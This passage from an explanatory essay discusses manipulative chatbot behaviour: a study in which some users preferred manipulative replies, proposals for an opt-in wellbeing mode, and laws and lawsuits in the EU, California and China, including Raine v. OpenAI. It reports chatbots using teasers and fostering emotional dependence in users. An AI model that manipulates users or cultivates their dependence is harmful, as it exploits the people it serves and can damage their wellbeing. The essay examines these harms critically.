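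Some evidence suggests that people can recognise manipulation and still like it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of manipulative and neutral replies. Most participants resisted the manipulation they noticed, but a smaller group accepted or preferred it when it was comforting, convenient or entertaining.

Anderson and colleagues propose that users should choose the wellbeing mode themselves and be able to leave it at any time. When the chatbot disagrees with a user, it should briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user should be able to overrule it. Huang and colleagues similarly let informed adults override the defaults, for example by asking for role-play.

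This works well for someone who wants a coach, but it does less for Ben, who has no reason to choose one. Anderson and colleagues suggest that in wellbeing mode the AI should look for signs such as repeated requests for reassurance or lost sleep, then name the pattern and ask whether the user wants a different role. Extending this to users who never opted in would reach more of those at risk, but it would also mean monitoring their distress when they hadn't asked for it. A modest compromise would be to let users choose the role but remove tactics that few would knowingly request, such as hinting at something without saying what it is.

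### Laws and intent

Shi and colleagues define manipulative chatbot behaviour by its effect on users, because it is often impossible to tell whether a developer intended it. Lawmakers have handled intent in different ways.

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban applies if a system's techniques have the objective or effect of seriously distorting people's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm, so a company can break it without meaning to hurt anyone. But the techniques must be subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive", and it is less clear whether that covers behaviour a model learned in training. A teaser that takes up a minute and a half of someone's time would fall well short of significant harm.

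California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, regulates particular features but leaves companies free to choose their optimisation target. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage use, but legislators removed that part.

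In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules barring providers of human-like AI from making emotional dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. That ban would not cover dependence that arises as a side effect, but the draft also required providers to intervene when users showed signs of dependence.

Courts may decide some of these questions. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT's design helped turn a homework tool into his confidant. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The parents claim, among other things, that the product was defective, which they could prove without showing that anyone at OpenAI wanted their son to depend on it.
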